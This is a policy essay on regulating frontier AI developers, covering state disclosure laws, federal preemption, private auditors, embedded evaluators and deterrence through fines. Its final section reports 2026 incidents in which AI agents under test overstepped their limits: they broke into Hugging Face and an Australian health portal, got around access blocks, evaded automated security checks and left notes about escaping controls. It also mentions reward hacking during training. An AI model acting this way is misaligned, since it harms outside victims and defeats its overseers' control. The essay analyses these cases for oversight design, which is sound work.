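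Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify", but the laws so far rely much more on trust than on verification. California's officials must review the incident reports that developers send, and the Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but no official has a routine way to discover that a statement is false. Kwon and Casper's criticism of SB 53 is therefore largely correct. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

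Americans for Responsible Innovation, which in October proposed a disclosure framework for internal use, argues that transparency alone is not enough. The texts of the two acts offer good support for this. Unlike a shareholder, someone who reads an alarming safety framework can do very little about it. Officials can do little more, because neither act lets them delay a release or order a developer to fix a problem. They can seek a penalty, but $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that would have to pay it.

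This is a stronger argument for adding powers than for giving up on disclosure, since the summaries might provide the first sign of a dangerous internal model.

Others want one light federal standard in place of state laws. Dean Ball, who has drafted a statute that would do this, advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI. One of the paper's writers has gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves show that companies and regulators recruit from the same small group of experts, but they don't discredit anyone's argument.

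Supporters of a federal standard have a reasonable point about cost. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and describing the same incident on several forms does not make that model safer. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most.

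The point is weaker for the laws in California and New York. They use the same definitions for most purposes, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline can send the same facts to California well before California's 15-day deadline. Crowell & Moring even says that these two laws and the one in Illinois have created a de facto national standard.

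### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrict these laws by executive order. The December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband money from states with laws it described as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

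In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, which override them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot by itself repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so both remain valid unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

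Federal pressure can stop or weaken state AI legislation even without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill died in the Senate after a House committee had approved it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

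Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of state laws during 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though lawyers could argue over whether the word "new" spares existing laws.

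Trahan's revised version, which she outlined on 19 November, would set a floor by overriding state laws that protect people less than the federal law and keeping those that protect people more. Somebody would have to compare the laws part by part. Suppose Congress required incident reports within five days and included no whistleblower protections. New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not, but California's whistleblower rules probably would. Developers would still have to follow several laws.

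The Democrats' new majorities make a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on state laws, though neither is certain. The party will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the number normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Both states can accept any future federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict, but New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

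## Private auditors and evaluators placed inside companies

Illinois will soon require an independent private body to audit every large developer each year, a requirement that California's legislators cut from SB 53. The main argument for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire people who understand advanced models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, attributes this to rigid public-sector rules for hiring, pay and management. A private firm can pay market salaries, use the same specialists at several developers and charge the developers rather than taxpayers.

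The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. Enron's collapse showed how badly this can go. One scandal cannot show how often auditors slant their reports, or whether paying them differently would stop it, but an experiment in India tested both.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Nobody trusted the reports, despite the scheme's safeguards. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing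 false reports could lose its certificate. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change this. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly picked about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

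1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, with the repeat readings as the measure of accuracy.

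Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors had put 73 percent of factories just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that were low enough to comply but not so low that they would look suspicious.

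Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the drop was not simply the result of more honest firms moving to the better-paid work.

The factories also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because honest audits changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened to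 close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300.

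### Measuring the same thing twice

The Gujarat reform relied on repeat readings, and a regulator could check some facts about an AI developer in the same way. If a private auditor sampled chip-hours from the scheduler log of Larkmoor, the fictional developer, the regulator's staff could recheck a random share of the sample. Thomas objects to one plan for licensed private auditors, arguing that the government would end up duplicating their tests. In Gujarat, however, repeating a fifth of the work was enough, at least in combination with the reform's other measures.

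But a repeat visit cannot settle whether a developer's risks are acceptable. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Part of the disagreement concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions. Another competent reviewer might have found the same survey good enough.

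Even honest figures can conflict and be hard to check if people have not agreed what they measure. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the speed-up in their own work as high as 12 times. METR gave the polls very little weight, since a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

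Central payment would still help with such judgments, because evaluators would not fear losing a client. A bonus for accuracy probably would not help. If a regulator paid reviewers for agreeing with one another, each would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the others. The regulator could instead show two evaluators the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. It would also have to adapt the random assignments, because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated financial audits, which have the same difficulty.

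### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first become large developers if that is later. The developer hires the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These rules stop a developer from directly paying for a good report, but they do less about the auditor's hope of being hired again the next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

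The auditor's access is the best part of the Illinois law. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, as Wilson Sonsini explains. California's officials have no automatic right to see the unredacted versions under SB 53.

Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the developer's duties under the act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. On that reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass.

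The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI safety auditors do not yet have a universally accepted equivalent of accountants' detailed standards. The law firms' accounts do not mention a public body that would inspect the auditors' work, like the one that inspects the work of auditors of American public companies.

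The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says the report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but does not make clear whether they get the unredacted version.

California, by contrast, is regulating auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how private verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reported. The March 2026 draft of AB 1405 banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosures, and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. California therefore has at least the beginnings of a system for checking auditors,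 which accounts of the Illinois law do not describe.

Neither California law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. In April, Thomas described SB 813 as a voluntary scheme in which a state commission would license verification organisations, and companies that passed verification would gain some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient organisation. Legislators may have changed these terms before the bill passed.

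The White House accord of September 2026 is the vaguest of the American schemes. Its signatories promise to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord does not specify how these auditors are funded, how much access they get or whom they report to, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. A developer could therefore keep its promise by commissioning anything from a thorough investigation to a week-long review by a friendly consultant.

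| Scheme | Who appoints | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who gets the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Developer and state officials; the public gets a summary | No inspector mentioned in legal summaries |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Company, from registered or licensed bodies | Presumably the company | Depends on the audit | The audited company, in drafts of AB 1405 | State agency for the register; a licensing commission in the April draft of SB 813 |
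| White House accord | Developer | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The public, after redactions | No official body |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI and the evaluators, by agreement | METR takes no fee; unclear for the others | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | No official body |

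### The evaluators already at work

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR had begun work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it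 disagrees with a redaction. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

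Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

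Redactions have already caused difficulty in a METR project separate from the embedded team's work. On 5 November, after about eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff, METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, could state that the companies had redacted almost nothing else important to its conclusions.

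Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. The access was still worth having, because it let METR reach a conclusion that nobody could have reached from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report alone. After reading the private version too, METR concluded that the public one understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

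OpenAI started with a smaller trial between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

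On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports, but it cannot include what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The published terms seem to support that criticism.

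Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo. An evaluator's contract cannot protect employees the way a whistleblower law can.

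The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people could still investigate a few questions well, but nobody should present their work as a review of the whole company.

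### A regulator run by its members

Thomas would go further and have the developers regulate one another under government supervision, as American securities brokers do. Brokers have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve major changes to its rules, and most of FINRA's directors must be independent of the industry.

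For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require developers above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a similar body. Thomas suggests building it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major developer except xAI. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further test results before release. The body could suspend a model released without them, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, but the agency could reverse them.

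Requiring all developers to follow the same rules is attractive because a careful developer would not lose customers to a careless one. Competitors who agreed on such rules privately might break antitrust law, but a statute could allow such an agreement.

The strongest objection is that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. FINRA's thousands of members differ in size and interests, but an AI body might have a dozen members, most of them eager to release models quickly. Thomas accepts that this would concentrate power, and proposes independent directors, strong whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. But if twelve companies each held a seat, an independent majority would require at least thirteen outsiders who understood the technology, and many people with that knowledge have worked for one of the companies.

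Thomas replies that a dozen developers would be easy to watch, while a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. Madoff is a poor example, because the SEC had examined his firm more than once without knowing what to check. An agency supervising the AI body would need its own experts to recognise a weak rule, yet the difficulty of hiring such experts was a main reason for using a private body. In *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a forum post that introduces the plan, Thomas also says that many details of its governance are still unspecified.

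### What an auditor can do that an inspector cannot

A private evaluator does not need a warrant because the company has invited it in. METR's staff can work in Anthropic's offices in California, where EU officials have no right of entry, and follow internal discussions as they happen. METR can also publish a critical opinion that an official might have to keep confidential. Anthropic's employees may speak more openly to an evaluator who cannot fine the company.

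An invited evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show. METR cannot question a former employee under oath or order a cloud company to produce Anthropic's bills, as a regulator with the right powers could. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the developer's own documents, which is a large improvement on an invitation, but a dishonest developer can leave out documents that the auditor does not know exist. Finding those may require a regulator who can demand records from suppliers.

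Confidentiality is a problem for both state inspectors and private evaluators. Under some statutes, an official who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison, whereas an evaluator is bound mainly by a contract. Developers also worry that an evaluator's staff will take what they learn to competitors, so they withhold more from evaluators than from inspectors. A state inspector can therefore make a better case for seeing the most sensitive material, provided the government can protect it from hackers.

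Neither a private evaluator nor a government inspector is certain to stay in place. Apollo's first assignment ends after four months, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to renew a voluntary agreement. An inspector is more secure as long as the law and the budget last, but President Trump ended the federal plan for quarterly compute reports with a single order.

Private auditors differ most from state inspectors in what they can do after finding a problem. An auditor can publish it or refuse to approve the company's account, which could embarrass a developer that is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was planning to do in November. Only the state can impose a fine or stop a release. The Gujarat factories that cut pollution were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator, so an AI audit is likely to achieve more if the full report goes to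 an official who can act on it. Illinois comes closest to this, since its attorney general should receive at least a redacted report, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

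## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of reporting and enforcement

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a program that carries out a long task with little or no human supervision. As far as the public record shows, officials heard about the break-ins from victims, company announcements and one late email, not from any filing or inspection.

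### Nine days and 84 days

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered the best-known attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) said it used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype that it never intended to release.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed models under test reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

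Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified the breach of its own network three days later. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

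By that time someone had alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' sources in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (The Straits Times). OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

The Australian case took much longer to become public. On 18 June, again in an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the information, and the agent got around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the incident in a review of its models' behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack.

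| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Channel | Direct contact between the companies | Email to a public mailbox for disclosures |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| Days from the start of the breach to notice | 9 | 84 |

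OpenAI found the Medicare breach sometime in August, after 44 to 74 of the 84 days had passed. It told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later. OpenAI said it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in California about a week before the email.

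The Australian government's own systems missed the breach of its health portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia, which runs Medicare, also processed only 27 percent of its confirmed data breaches on time between 2019 and 2025, according to an audit cited in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

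Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest tests about three months late. Meta has also said that its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

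### Did California's reporting duty apply?

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but on a plain reading its definition of a "critical safety incident" fits these cases badly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which appears in the public accounts. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

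The Hugging Face attack comes closest to that last category. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI could argue that evading a check is different from deceiving anyone. It could also cite the law's exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", since it had asked the models to hack. That exception probably does not help it much, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive the company running it. It is harder to judge whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, though OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

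If the attack qualified, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered it. Counted from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline fell on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. If the alert of 27 June already revealed a critical incident, the report was due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour limit, not yet in force, would then have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. But the staff who let the test continue would probably not have reported a critical incident to a state.

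The definition fits the Medicare incident less well, because the agent got around the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. Anthropic's cases may also fall outside the definition, because if the company had set up its tests wrongly, the models may not have needed to deceive it to reach outside systems. SB 53 does cover models that a developer never sells, but the EU's incident duties may not cover the prototype that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

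Officials have said little about the definition. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face attack and monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, but the California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not mention SB 53.

Australian officials thought from the start that OpenAI had probably not broken the law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained instead about the quality of OpenAI's notice and said companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right address.

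### Would a filing, an inspection or an order have been faster?

A quarterly filing would have come too late to help Hugging Face. Under the timetable in the American draft, OpenAI would have reported on April to June by 15 July, two days after the attack ended. The model form that Tarnfield, the fictional developer, filled in would not have helped either, because it is missing a necessary question about agents exceeding their permissions.

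Adding the question would not be enough to catch the Medicare breach. OpenAI could honestly have reported nothing in July, because it had not yet looked, and its October filing would have arrived 35 days after the email it actually sent. The form would also have to require developers to search their agents' logs each quarter for unauthorised access to outside systems. If such a search had found the breach in time for the July filing, Australia could have heard about it 57 days sooner.

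In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, suggests that developers provide regular updates on their tests, including how agents reach an answer as well as whether they succeed. OpenAI's findings support her suggestion. The company discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, which would have counted as success if only test scores were reported.

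An inspection had a better chance of revealing the danger to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had known about the first warning for about six weeks. A regulator that visited once at a random time in each half of the year would have had just under a one-in-four chance of arriving during those weeks. A permanent team, like those at the largest banks, would have been there throughout. It would still have had to recognise the warning as serious, which OpenAI's staff did not. An examiner with no stake in finishing the test might have been more cautious.

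Inspectors can also choose which weeks to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review was independent, but it did not cover the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

OpenAI was already under an information order before either breach. Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* that the coalition served the company with a subpoena on 12 June. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and the company's models, among other subjects. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet about two weeks before the subpoena, but the states were mainly interested in how its products affected users and had no reason to ask about escaped agents.

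Such an order would have been more useful after the first disclosure. On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding a few other cases in which its models had used people's accounts on outside services. A federal regulator could have ordered every large developer that day to search its logs and report within 30 days. OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia, and the regulator could have passed on the news.

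An incident report would suit the Medicare case if the law's definition of an incident covered unauthorised access that harms nobody. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days, but it would not have shortened the longer period before OpenAI noticed the breach. The law would therefore need both a deadline and a duty to look for breaches.

### The demands that followed

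After OpenAI announced its part in the attack, American officials relied on general powers to investigate. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had apparently left for itself about escaping its controls. A preservation letter makes destroying records much riskier, but it does not give officials any documents.

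Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 24 August, demanding OpenAI's safety protocols, records of how its models had behaved and an account of the damage. The official announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026), names Altman as well as the company. The investigation is based on the state's consumer protection laws, which is awkward because the main victim was another technology company. Alabama may have to argue that OpenAI misled customers about its safety practices, or that the attack put their data at risk.

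Bonta opened California's formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, 72 days after OpenAI's announcement. He asked about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, a request broad enough to cover Medicare as well as Hugging Face. Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also looking into OpenAI and other developers, and that its investigation seemed likely to escalate. The FTC can demand reports without suspecting an offence, as it did with the salt producers.

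These investigations may establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, which no public document fully explains. However, each state has to write its own questions and find people who understand the answers. OpenAI's lawyers may be answering similar questions from several states while no single office sees all the replies, a problem that also arose when two SEC offices examined Madoff.

Australia had fewer powers. Its government launched a forensic investigation and a rapid review led by the prime minister's department, but developers still decide whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents.

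The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is strange, since the government was the victim and could have made the report itself. Ministers described the damage as minor, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences in Australia.

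### When silence pays

A fine deters a company from withholding a report only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds what the company gains by not reporting. For a hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005 percent of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $600 million.

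The table shows how likely discovery must be before silence stops paying. It assumes that the company always receives the maximum fine.

| What silence is worth | $1 million fine (California) | $3 million fine (New York, later violations) | $600 million fine (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Above 50% | Above 17% | Above 0.1% |
| $30 million | Silence always pays | Silence always pays | Above 5% |
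| $385 million, a week's revenue | Silence always pays | Silence always pays | Above 64% |

California could allege several violations at once, such as an unreported incident, a misleading statement and a breach of the developer's own safety framework. That would raise the maximum fine to $3 million, which is still trivial for this company. The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but if a regulator almost never discovers hidden incidents, the fine would have to be even larger to deter developers from hiding the most damaging ones.

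The Medicare breach was probably hard to discover from outside, since the Australian government had not noticed it in 12 weeks. OpenAI reported it although no AI law in Australia required this. The company may have wanted to do the right thing, but it also had other reasons to report it. By the time OpenAI found the breach, or soon afterwards, 15 states had told it to preserve its records, and somebody searching those records might have found the breach too. OpenAI had also filed confidential papers for a share sale in June, and investors might have sued if they later learned of a hidden incident.

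A company's gain from silence also depends on how the law treats companies that report. Suppose an honest report costs a developer $20 million in delays and investigations, and also leads to a $50 million fine for poor security. Silence therefore saves $70 million if nobody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the extra penalty for concealment must exceed $280 million to make honesty the cheaper choice:

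0.20 × ($70 million + $280 million) = $70 million

Now suppose the law waives the $50 million fine for a developer that reports on time. Honesty costs only $20 million, and the extra penalty for concealment needs to exceed just $30 million:

0.20 × ($70 million + $30 million) = $20 million

Under the waiver, a developer could let its agents escape repeatedly and avoid a fine each time by reporting promptly. A narrower protection would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence against the company but let them gather evidence elsewhere. The waiver could also expire if the developer failed to fix the problem.

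Fines for concealment would not have shortened the initial delay of 44 to 74 days in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could not conceal an incident it had not noticed. If anything, a severe penalty for hiding known incidents gives developers a reason not to look for them. The law should therefore punish developers for failing to search their logs, even when nobody can prove what they knew.

### Sanctions other than fines

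Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than a state fine. If the hypothetical company expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10 percent, each week of delay costs it about $38 million, or 38 times California's maximum penalty. After the July attack, OpenAI chose to pause some work on its models and delay the release of Astra.

A regulator with the power to order a pause could stop a dangerous test without waiting for a court to decide on a fine. It should be reluctant to use the same power to punish a late report. If developers expect every report to stop their work for a month, they will have a much stronger reason not to report. A better sanction for late reporting would be to make the developer pay for an outside examination of its logs and publish the result.

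Criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents because many offences require intent. An agent cannot be guilty of a crime, and its developer's staff may not have intended the break-in or even known about it. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. It has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

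An equivalent law for AI would shift the argument from what the developer intended to whether its precautions were adequate. The developer would have to show that it monitored its tests and acted on warnings, so an ignored alert like the one of 27 June could become important evidence. But nobody has settled what counts as adequate for AI agents, so a careful developer could be prosecuted for an escape that the best available safeguards would not have stopped.

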